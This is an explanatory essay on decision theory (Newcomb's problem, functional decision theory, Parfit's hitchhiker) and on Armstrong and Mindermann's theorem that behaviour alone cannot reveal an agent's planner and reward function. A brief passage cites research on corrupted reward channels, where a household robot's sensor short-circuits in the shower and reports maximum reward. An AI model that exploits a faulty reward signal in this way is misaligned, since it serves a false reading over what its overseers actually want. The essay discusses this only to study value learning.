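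The exact imitator makes the same choices between the boxes as the evidential agent, but her preferences differ. Suppose we ask each agent whether she would rather learn that she found the million after taking both boxes or after taking only the opaque one. The evidential agent prefers to have taken both, since that leaves her $1,000 richer, while the imitator prefers to have taken one, because she dislikes taking both as much as losing $800,000. So the two descriptions differ in content, but an observer can't tell which is true of an agent from her choices in Newcomb's problem alone.

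### What varying the offer can reveal

An observer who assumes that the agent wants only money can learn much more. A causal agent who wants only money takes both boxes for any positive K, so if the observed agent ever refuses to, and isn't confused, she does not follow CDT. The observer can then vary q and K to check whether she switches at K = (2q − 1)M.

Even then, her choices may not reveal her evaluation rule. If she follows risk-weighted expected utility, taking one box is worth r(q)M and taking both is worth K + r(1 − q)M. With r(p) = p², she switches to taking both when K reaches [q² − (1 − q)²]M, which simplifies to (2q − 1)M. An evidential agent with this aversion to risk therefore makes the same choices as one who averages, for every reliability, prize and visible sum. The observer would need a different kind of gamble, such as Allais's, to tell them apart. Other attitudes to risk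 do change her choices in this problem. With r(p) = p³ and a 90% reliable predictor, she switches when K reaches $728,000.

Varying q and K also doesn't distinguish an evidential agent from an updateless one, because both compare the same two sums. Making both boxes transparent would distinguish them, because an evidential agent who can see the contents learns nothing about them from her choice and so takes both. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in his undergraduate class argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and agreed after some discussion that this reasoning also supported taking only one box when both are transparent. Few of them, then, were evidential decision theorists, and an observer who inferred EDT from their answers to the original problem would have been wrong.

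### Parfit's hitchhiker

Commitment matters more plainly in a case from Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss in *Functional Decision Theory*. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town if she will pay on arrival. He cannot enforce the deal, but he is good at judging whether people will pay. Suppose the fare is $1,000, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time, both for people who will pay and for people who won't.

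Once the traveller is in town, her rescue is in the past and she knows that it happened. If she wants only to live and to keep her money, she has no reason to pay under either CDT or EDT. The driver will probably have foreseen this and left her behind. An updateless agent compares whole policies as they looked in the desert:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Keep the money: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

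So she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares justify paying by proposing a new supposition rule. In *functional decision theory* (FDT), the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced each choice, and lets everything that depends on the procedure vary with it, including other people's predictions of what she will do.

A causal agent can also get to town if she minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000, because she will pay when she arrives and the driver can see that she will. On this view, natural selection may have given us an aversion to breaking promises, and faces that reveal when we are lying, without changing our decision theory.

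We can tell these travellers apart by changing the driver. Let a be the driver's accuracy, F the fare and D the cost of dying. The updateless traveller pays only if F is less than (2a − 1)D/a. This limit is almost $990,000 for the original driver and zero for a driver who guesses at random. The honourable traveller pays any driver she has promised to pay, as long as the fare is less than keeping her promise is worth to her. If the driver asks for no promise and picks up people he expects to pay, the updateless traveller still pays, but the honourable traveller doesn't, because she has no promise to keep. To imitate the updateless traveller in every case, a causal agent would again need a want that changes with the driver's accuracy.

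Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, applies the same idea to blackmail. Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, which would hurt them both. If Donald is known to put his own interests first, Stormy can expect him to pay. An FDT agent refuses and is therefore less likely to receive such threats. But a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission also refuses, and is less likely to be threatened for the same reason. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent who cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this situation practically never arises.

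The explanations differ about what happens when a blackmailer turns up. The proud man gets what he most wants by refusing, whereas an FDT agent who cares only about his reputation and money refuses and is ruined, even if the blackmailer asks for a single dollar and will never return. Schwarz finds this insane, but he admits that Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

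### Who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma?

Schwarz also discusses a *prisoner's dilemma* between Twinky and her clone, who must each decide whether to confess to a crime.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year each | Twinky 10 years, clone goes free |
| Twinky confesses | Twinky goes free, clone 10 years | 5 years each |

If Twinky cares only about her own sentence, confessing is better for her whatever her clone does, so a causal agent confesses. An evidential agent who thinks the clone will match her choice with probability m expects 10 − 9m years if she stays silent and 5m years if she confesses, so she stays silent if m is above 5/7.

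Schwarz instead has Twinky care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. With these sentences, silence is then only weakly dominant. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces their total from ten years to two, but if the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. If she cares slightly less about her clone's sentence than her own, she prefers silence only if she expects the clone to stay silent too.

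The economist Ken Binmore, whose *Playing Fair* appeared in 1994, would deny that a caring Twinky is in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, a game's payoffs already encode what the players would choose, so cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is impossible by definition. If Twinky stays silent out of concern for her clone, years in prison are the wrong payoffs, and with the right ones she is playing a different game.

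But the argument from payoffs to choice has a gap. Suppose Twinky would confess if she knew that her clone had stayed silent, and also if she knew that her clone had confessed. Those choices give us the payoffs in the table. To conclude that she will confess when she *doesn't* know, we need the sure-thing principle and the assumption that her choice gives her no relevant evidence about her clone's. An evidential agent rejects that assumption, so she confesses whenever she knows what the clone did but stays silent when she doesn't. Binmore's definition rules her out only with the help of a supposition rule. Her behaviour also distinguishes her from a Twinky who cares enough about her clone to stay silent even after learning that the clone has done so.

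David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), kept the payoffs and changed the rule for choosing. His *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, while a *straightforward maximizer* chooses whatever gives her the highest payoff at the time. Suppose that the payoff is 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Half the population are constrained. Two constrained people recognize each other and cooperate in 60% of their meetings, a straightforward person exploits a constrained one in 10% of meetings between the two types, and all other meetings end in mutual defection. Constrained people then average about 0.42 and straightforward people about 0.37. If the rate of exploitation rises to 30%, straightforward people do better, averaging 0.43 to the constrained people's 0.38.

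Gauthier concluded that when people can read each other well enough, it is rational both to be disposed to constrain oneself and to act on that disposition. Causal decision theorists can accept that the disposition is useful but deny that acting on it is rational. Schwarz draws this distinction in discussing *binding*, by which an agent turns her later self into something like an automaton that executes a plan. He is somewhat sympathetic to the view that ideally rational agents need this ability, but he thinks someone who has bound herself to take one box doesn't decide to take it when the time comes. If he is right, some cooperation doesn't come from the cooperator's decision theory or her wants at the moment of acting.

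Amartya Sen objected to putting every motive into one ranking. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If you help someone because their suffering makes you feel worse, you act from sympathy. If their suffering leaves you no worse off but you think it wrong and act to stop it, you act from commitment, and may knowingly choose what is worse for you. Binmore can still give a committed Twinky payoffs that match her silence. We could predict her choice from those payoffs, but we couldn't learn from them whether silence made her life go better.

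### A want that no calculation can satisfy

Schwarz's agent who wants not to maximize expected utility is a problem for Hume's idea that the two parts are independent. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* makes the problem worse by giving her a second desire, for apples. Suppose she values an apple at 1, a banana at 0, and maximizing expected utility at −2, and she may take one fruit.

- If only the apple maximizes expected utility, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1. The banana is worth 0, so it is better than the apple.
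- If only the banana maximizes expected utility, it is worth −2. The apple is worth 1, so it is better than the banana.
- If both maximize expected utility, the apple is worth −1 and the banana is worth −2, so they don't tie after all.

Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. If she instead wants to maximize expected utility, and doing so is worth +2 to her, we can consistently suppose either that the apple is best, at 3 to the banana's 0, or that the banana is best, at 2 to the apple's 1. Her wish to choose rationally then doesn't determine which choice is rational.

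Hume's claim therefore needs a restriction on wants, because the contradiction arises when an option's value depends on the theory's verdict about that same option. The restriction can still allow some desires about how one decides. For example, someone may want to have thought for ten minutes before choosing, and we can find out whether she did without knowing which option was best.

### Parts that constrain one another

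The components of a decision theory are not fully independent of each other either. An agent can calculate what to do with almost any combination of evaluation rule, supposition rule and rule for choices over time, but some combinations lead her to make plans she will want to abandon.

In a two-stage version of Allais's choice between A and B, the organizer first checks whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1–89. If it is, he pays her $1 million and she has no choice to make. If not, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Under the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², she prefers A to B, so she plans beforehand to take the million. Her utilities are the same if she reaches the choice, and the million still scores 1, but the gamble now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she wants to gamble.

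Brian Weatherson's *Single Choice Principle* rules this out. He argues that when an agent has only one real choice to make, it must be rational to plan an action if and only if it is rational to take it when the time comes. He concludes that r(p) must equal p, which leaves ordinary expected utility. A principle about choices over time therefore also determines how to score a gamble. Peter Hammond proved a related result in 1988. If an agent treats the same remaining choice the same way wherever it occurs in a larger problem, and her preferences are continuous, she must rank her options at each point as an expected utility maximizer would.

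A resolute theorist replies that the plan covers the whole gamble, including the 89 tickets that guarantee a million, while the later choice covers only what remains once those tickets are ruled out. Weatherson himself notes that breaking his principle doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss. This seems a reasonable defence, but it requires the resolute agent to take the million when her own rule ranks the gamble higher. To keep her unusual evaluation rule, she must therefore also adopt an unusual rule for choices over time.

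The supposition rule has similar connections. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer never has reason to refuse free information, provided, among other things, that looking does not affect what is at stake. Suppose that an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor has taken this into account. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, and she expects $101,000 if she does it. She expects $900,000 if she keeps the box shut and takes it alone, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

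A causal agent would pay nothing to avoid looking, because looking can't change what is in the box. An updateless agent doesn't need to pay either, since she can look and still take one box. Whether information can hurt an agent depends on both her supposition rule and her rule for choices over time.

### Acts and policies

One way to resolve the dispute over commitment is to say that the two sides are answering different questions. The best policy for the hitchhiker includes paying the driver, but once the hitchhiker is in town, the best act is to keep the money. Will MacAskill takes a view of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If he is right, CDT and updateless choice can both be correct, and a hitchhiker who keeps the money acts rationally while following a bad policy.

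Some defenders of updateless choice reject this compromise. They think a decision problem should be a situation we could actually put an agent in, and that we should judge her way of deciding by how she fares there. In the hitchhiker's case, the traveller's way of deciding determines both what the driver sees and what happens in town. An adviser who considers only her beliefs and options on arrival leaves out the part of the problem that involves the driver.

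He may also fail to notice when an agent could not face the problem as described. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does no harm. People often use this case against EDT, because a causal agent who enjoys smoking will smoke and an evidential agent may refuse. But if everyone in the population enjoys smoking and follows CDT, they all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking is then no evidence of the lesion, so a causal agent who knows what sort of agent she is cannot also believe that the statistics linking smoking to cancer apply to her.

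Another argument concerns what makes many decisions the work of a single agent. An agent's decisions generally serve common purposes, so good advice should not set them against each other. Advice to keep the money once she reaches town would save her $1,000, but it would probably prevent her from being rescued in the first place.

This argument is persuasive for the hitchhiker, who wants to survive the whole time, but weaker for the stranger's coin. Suppose the stranger asks for $100 after tails, and would have paid $10,000 after heads to anyone disposed to pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But after tails the agent may care only about the world she turns out to live in, in which case refusing doesn't defeat any purpose she still has. Observers could describe her as wanting money and deciding again after each observation, or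 as caring about different worlds depending on how the coin fell. The second description moves her rule for choices over time into her utilities, as happened with the imitator's supposition rule.

An updateless agent also needs a standpoint from before her observations, not just her current beliefs, and it is often unclear which of the things she knows she should set aside. Causal and evidential agents don't face this question.

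### Ranking theories by their results

We can use the one-boxers' greater winnings to rank decision theories only if all the competitors have the same utility function. The evidential agent and her causal imitator both tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, so we cannot conclude from their winnings that EDT is better than CDT. We also cannot compare agents' scores on their own utility functions, because the units of those scales are arbitrary. Even when the competitors share a utility function, the result may not carry over to agents with other wants. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he expects causal agents who care about others to do well too.

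The ranking also depends on when we start counting. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay a dollar do better than those who accept ruin. If we count whole lives, we must also include the threats that nobody made because the victim would have refused.

Finally, we have to choose the problems. Schwarz describes *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which the clear box again holds $1,000, but the demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon makes no mistakes, agents who would take one box in the original get $1,000 in the Revenge, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. If predictors are right 90% of the time in both problems, one-boxers earn more on average across the two problems only if the original comes up at least slightly more often than the Revenge.

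Defenders of FDT may call the Revenge unfair. As Schwarz quotes them, Yudkowsky and Soares claim better results for FDT only where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour. This condition excludes a demon who punishes people for following FDT whatever they choose. The Revenge depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, so the condition excludes it only if "behaviour" means behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge less fair than the original problem. In both, the demon detects a disposition and rewards people for having it.

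A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that people judge each other's trustworthiness all the time and reward it, while vengeful demons are rare. This is a better defence than an appeal to fairness because it rests on which problems agents really face. Schwarz answers that such cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and someone with those wants may have an ordinary causal reason to be trustworthy.

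## The theorem that a policy does not determine its planner and reward

In the puzzles so far, an observer could rule out some explanations by offering the agent further choices, such as one with a less reliable predictor or a gamble without a sure million. In a 2018 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who already knows every choice the agent would make. They proved that if he assumes nothing about how she turns wants into choices, he can learn nothing about what she wants from her behaviour.

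### The setting

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a world by its states, the actions available, a starting state and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. This is a standard model in reinforcement learning, except that they leave out the reward function. A candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every pair of a state and an action. A policy assigns one action to each state. It can still represent behavior that depends on the past, because a state can include the agent's whole history, and it can approximate randomness with a pseudo-random rule.

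The observer knows how the world works and the agent's entire policy. He can predict everything she does, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. Unlike the people who saw only Alice's walk to the doughnut shop, he doesn't lack data.

The observer doesn't know the agent's planner or her reward function. The planner specifies what she would do under every possible reward function, for example if she wanted money, wanted company, or wanted to lose at chess. Her policy is the planner's output for just one of these, her actual reward function.

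### Two short proofs

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 makes two claims:

- For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first claim holds because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. This planner returns π when given R, so the planner and R together fit π. The second claim follows from the meaning of "can produce", since a planner p that can produce π must do so for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first proof trivial and the second even more so.

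Forbidding planners that ignore their input would not let a policy determine its planner and reward. We could start with a planner that returns a sensible policy for every reward function and change only its output for R, so that it returns π. The new planner's output depends on the reward function, and R still fits the agent's behaviour.

### Four explanations of one smoker

Suppose a woman never smokes at home and always smokes at parties. Her world has two states and two actions, and we know her whole policy. The table gives four planner-reward pairs that produce it.

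| Planner | Home, abstain | Home, smoke | Party, abstain | Party, smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tempted: adds 1.5 to the reward for smoking at parties, then takes the highest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

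The top three are the *degenerate pairs*, which exist for every policy. In the indifferent pair, the planner contains the whole policy and the woman wants nothing. In the greedy pair, the reward function contains the whole policy, giving 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She gets the highest possible reward at every step, so a planner that looked far ahead would choose the same actions. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function, so she dislikes everything she does and always picks what she dislikes most.

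In the fourth pair, she would rather not smoke anywhere but gives in when she is in company. Her friends might explain her behavior this way. They might also accept the greedy pair, since some people do enjoy smoking only at parties. The greedy pair sounds reasonable here because the policy is so small. If a reward function copied the policy of a person's whole life, it would imply that she wanted every spelling mistake she ever made.

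The pairs have conflicting implications for whether a friend should take away her cigarettes at a party. Doing so would not change her reward under the indifferent pair, would lower it by 1 under the greedy pair, and would raise it by 1 under either of the other two. Those two differ when she is at home, where the anti-greedy pair implies that the friend should pressure her to take a cigarette.

If a planner and reward fit a policy, reversing the signs of both gives another pair that fits it. This holds for any such pair, including the tempted one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. When −p receives −R, the two minus signs cancel, so it returns the same policy as p does for R. Behavior that fits an account in which someone wants a thing and pursues it fairly well therefore also fits one in which she wants the opposite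 and pursues it correspondingly badly.

### How much ignorance could cost

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants might still look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever she wants. The policy's *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

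Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If any error in the signal is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or whether the shower is good and the reading for baking cakes is false. They proved that under this condition, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

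The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. With rewards between −1 and 1, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the reward function R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart. Call their values M and m. The largest possible regret is M − m.
2. Suppose the assistant's policy is worth v under R. Its regret is then M − v.
3. Under −R every value changes sign, so the assistant's policy is worth −v and the best policy is worth −m. Its regret is v − m.
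4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

Since the person's behaviour fits both R and −R, the assistant can't find out which regret it faces.

A single choice between two actions shows that the bound can't be raised. The largest possible regret is 2, which comes from taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that always takes the left-hand action risks this. If it ignores everything it knows about the person and tosses a fair coin, its worst-case regret is only 1, because it gets 0 on average when the actions are worth 1 and −1. This is the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve. A biased coin does worse, because the action it picks less often might be the better one. If the coin picks one action 70% of the time, for example, the worst-case regret is 1.4.

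Ruling out most reward functions doesn't let the assistant guarantee a low loss either, as long as two opposed ones remain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two possible reward functions, each rewarding a different state. No policy does better in the worst case than moving back and forth, which loses half the attainable value whichever reward function is true.

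A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this part contained little new, because a planner plays the same role as the error in the robot's signal. Both are unrestricted and stand between the true reward function and what the observer sees. This seems right. The reviewer thought the paper's more original contribution was its argument that preferring simple explanations does not help.

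Another reviewer objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. That may be true of a machine that only imitates people, but one meant to correct the smoker's mistakes has to choose between the four pairs, because which of her actions count as mistakes depends on the pair.

Some machines seem to improve on the people they learn from. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The theorem allows for such successes, but it implies that the trips alone could not have revealed the travellers' preferences, so the project also needed an assumption about how travellers choose. For routes, it is reasonable to assume that people mostly try to choose what they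 like best, but the same assumption would lead us to conclude that the smoker likes smoking at parties.

### Why more environments do not help

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers knew from the start that several reward functions could fit the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided this ambiguity into two kinds.

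*Representational* ambiguity arises because rewards, like utilities, are measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero point and unit. Amin and Singh also include the reward function that gives every state the same value. No experiment can rule that function out, because every policy is optimal for an agent indifferent between all states. They don't consider this a serious failure.

*Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1, an empty chamber at 0 and water at some unknown amount between the two. A maze with cheese on one side and water on the other shows only that the mouse prefers cheese. If a second maze shows that it prefers guaranteed water to an even chance of cheese or nothing, water must be worth at least 1/2, and each further maze can halve the remaining range. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange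 the environment in any way needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as possible.

Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Suppose the mouse is cautious instead, and weights the chance of cheese by its square, as in the risk-weighted rule. A 50% chance of cheese is worth 0.25 to it, so it would choose water worth only 0.3. A cautious mouse that values water at 0.3 behaves exactly like an averaging mouse that values it at about 0.55, no matter how the experimenter varies the chance of cheese.

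The experimenter could distinguish these two mice with gambles that involve all three outcomes. But Theorem 1 allows any planner, and we can treat a thousand mazes as one large environment in which the starting state determines which maze the mouse enters. The mouse's behavior across all the mazes is then a single policy, and both proofs apply as before. Adding mazes therefore extends the policy without giving us any information about the planner. Even if we require the planner to work the same way in every maze, the mouse could still hate cheese and always choose what it hates most.

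Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as the source of a third kind of ambiguity, much larger than what remains when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers agents who choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula. Their behaviour in one environment does not fully determine the reward function. For example, we could pay the smoker 1 for each evening at a party, and on every evening charge her 0.9 times the chance that she will be at a party on the next. If she values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's, each charge cancels the present value of the payment she expects the next evening, so she has no reason to change what she does. The reward functions that fit her behaviour differ only by adjustments of this sort, whereas every reward function fits when the planner is unknown.

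According to Rawat and Rust, economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have the same problem as researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, and both begin by assuming that people maximize expected reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a method has to assume how rewards lead to behaviour or learn it from extra data. They train a system on behaviour whose true rewards are already known. This can work well, but somebody must first supply those rewards, and the theorem implies that they can't come from the behaviour.

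### The older theorem about search

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result a *No Free Lunch* theorem, after a result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). Wolpert and Macready compared algorithms that search for the lowest-cost point by checking one new point at a time, and showed that any two of them perform equally well on average over all possible cost functions.

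An example with three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible cost functions. An algorithm checks one point and uses the result to choose a second. However it chooses, it will find the costs 0 and 0 for two of the eight functions, 0 and 1 for two, 1 and 0 for two, and 1 and 1 for two. A clever algorithm therefore does no better than a foolish one across the eight functions, because the cost of one point can't be used to predict the cost of another.

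Both theorems remove any connection between what someone has observed and what he wants to know. But Wolpert and Macready average over all cost functions with equal weight, while Theorem 1 involves no averages or probabilities and states only that a suitable planner or reward function exists. The regret bound concerns the worst case, which Wolpert and Macready's theorems don't directly address. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm may sometimes beat another badly and never lose badly to it, even though the two perform equally well on average.

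Averaging over planners gives a closer parallel. Suppose each of the smoker's four rewards must be 0 or 1. Then there are 16 reward functions and 4 policies, and so 4¹⁶ planners, or more than four billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce her policy. So if an observer considers all planners equally likely whatever her reward function is, learning her policy won't change his beliefs about her reward function.

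Nobody really thinks that all planners are equally likely, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs *some* view about which are likely before a person's policy can be evidence for one reward function over another. Wolpert and Macready make a similar point about search. Most real problems have some structure, but that is no reason to choose a particular algorithm unless we know what the structure is and choose accordingly. Similarly, people are fairly rational, but the observer has to know in what respects, and can't learn this from their behaviour.

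### What a decision theorist should conclude

A decision theorist could fairly object that most of these planners are not decision theories, since nobody defends a rule that ignores what the agent wants. CDT, EDT and updateless choice all respond to the agent's utilities, so none of them makes the woman's behaviour compatible with every reward function. If smoking at home has no further consequences and she follows any of these theories, she can't have a higher reward for smoking there than for abstaining. Someone who accepts only a short list of planners can therefore reject the claim that every reward function fits.

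Despite this complaint, the claim that a fixed planner can explain any policy it can produce still holds. The claim would be harmless if each decision theory could produce only a few policies, but when rewards can attach to acts, a planner that maximizes expected reward can produce every policy by using the reward function that copies it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who gets 1 for taking one box, 0 for taking both and nothing from the money will take one box under CDT, EDT or updateless choice. The causal imitator in the previous section had a subtler reward function of this kind. Her dislike of taking both boxes depended on her opinion of the predictor, and a reward on states and acts can represent that dependence if the state includes her opinion.

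Armstrong and Mindermann's model contains no predictors. What happens next in it depends only on the current state and the act, so the supposition rules would rarely disagree. But their proofs assume nothing about the world except that a planner takes reward functions and returns policies, so they apply equally to worlds with predictors.

We could try to prevent this by attaching rewards only to outcomes. An expected utility maximizer who cared only about money then couldn't make the common choices in Allais's problem. But Everitt and colleagues, who attach rewards only to states, remark that this makes little formal difference, because a larger set of states can reproduce rewards for actions. A state might record what the agent has just done, or that she has passed up a sure million. The restriction therefore excludes some behavior only if we also limit how finely outcomes may be described,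 as Broome, Dreier and Pettit proposed for other reasons. Without such a limit, a decision theorist who is certain that an agent follows CDT still can't be wrong about anything she does, and learns nothing about her wants beyond a list of her acts.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what a person wants is a fact about her, even if it is also relevant to how we ought to treat her. The theorem shows that the facts about what she does don't determine what she wants. Facts can fail to determine other facts even when no value judgements are involved. If we know only that two whole numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but somebody may still have multiplied 3 by 4.

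So the theorem rules out a unique split based on behaviour alone, but leaves open whether the agent has two parts that correspond to a planner and a reward function. The chess program with two modules has both parts, yet the degenerate pairs fit its moves as well as they fit any other agent's.

The theorem also doesn't count against independence, which Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions assume. Because a planner returns a policy for every reward function, we can always change the reward function and keep the planner. These definitions make it hard to represent the agent who wants to have decided cautiously, because her reward depends on which planner she uses, and a reward function in this setting can depend only on the state and the act.

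## Why preferring the simplest explanation does not restore the split

Many pairs of planners and reward functions fit the smoker's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the pair with the shortest description does not help us separate her planner from her reward function, although scientists usually keep the simplest theory when several fit their data. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he initially thought simplicity might help. He and Mindermann prove one part of their argument and only conjecture the other, and the conjecture is much easier to doubt.

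### How simplicity helps with prediction

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for prediction, similar to the one for search. Suppose a machine returns 0 or 1 for each of ten inputs, and we have seen it return 0 for the first six. If we think all rules are equally likely, the next output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

We can make a prediction if we think simple rules are more likely, because "always 0" is simpler than "0 six times, then 1, 0, 0, 1". The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million nines have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no short program can print a million digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die. The usual *simplicity prior* halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program, so an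 explanation whose program is 20 bits longer than its rival's starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states the standard theorem that limits this dependence. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the same for every object.

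People still disagree about whether any of this justifies preferring simple hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory does not, because equally efficient algorithms favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out key parts of the theory that rule out such algorithms. But they defend algorithms that favour simplicity as a practical basis for learning, and don't claim the theory shows that simple hypotheses are true. Armstrong and Mindermann don't need to settle this dispute, because they let the observer prefer simplicity and ask what the observer would then believe.

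### The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any

Since every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour, an observer's verdict depends entirely on the weights he gave the pairs beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these weights can't put the degenerate pairs far behind. With some invented numbers, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits a person's policy, and suppose that its shortest program is 1,000,000 bits long.
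2. Apply the planner to the reward function. This takes one short instruction and produces the policy.
3. Use the policy to build the indifferent pair, whose planner copies it, or the greedy pair, whose reward function copies it. Changing the signs of the greedy pair produces the anti-greedy one.
4. If steps 2 and 3 add at most 300 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,300 bits. No compatible pair has a program shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

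Proposition 7 states this result with a constant c in place of the 300 bits. The degenerate pairs are at most c more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The greedy pair is short even though its reward function scores everything the person would ever do. When we fit a curve to data, we can reject a theory that just lists the data because the list is long. The greedy pair doesn't need a list, because its reward function can run whatever compact program generates the person's behaviour and check whether an action matches the result. For the smoker, that program could be as short as "smoke only at parties".

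Proposition 8 concerns reversing the signs of both a planner and its reward function. This adds little to their program, and doing it again restores the original, so neither version's program can be much longer than the other's. This is true of every compatible pair, including the one the smoker's friends would accept. Simplicity is therefore little help in distinguishing a woman who would rather not smoke but gives in at parties from one who would like to smoke everywhere but perversely abstains at home.

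### What the proof assumes about the language

Both propositions require a *c-reasonable* language. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function and turning a policy into a reward function that copies it. A language is c-reasonable if the conversions in the proof, which combine these operations, never add more than c bits to the shortest program for a pair. Without this condition, the result can fail, because someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program.

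The propositions follow almost immediately from the condition, so the argument depends on whether the languages we would want to use satisfy it for a small c. Ordinary programming languages seem to, since finding the action with the highest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison. The invented language fails because its designer built the answer into it, which required already knowing what the person wanted. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question, and they leave how small c should be to intuition.

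Human minds may work rather like the invented language. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which makes it easy to see other people as wanting roughly what we want and making familiar mistakes. He compares this with explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry, which comes easily to us but is much more complex than electromagnetism if you have to describe Thor's mind from scratch. If he is right, the friends' account of the smoker seems simple to them because they already have most of it in their heads, and a machine without built-in empathy would need a longer description.

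The theorem about switching languages is less reassuring here than in prediction. When predicting, an observer who starts with an odd language may give too much weight to some bad theories, but those theories eventually make false predictions and he can drop them. But compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so he can't correct the language's initial bias by watching the person.

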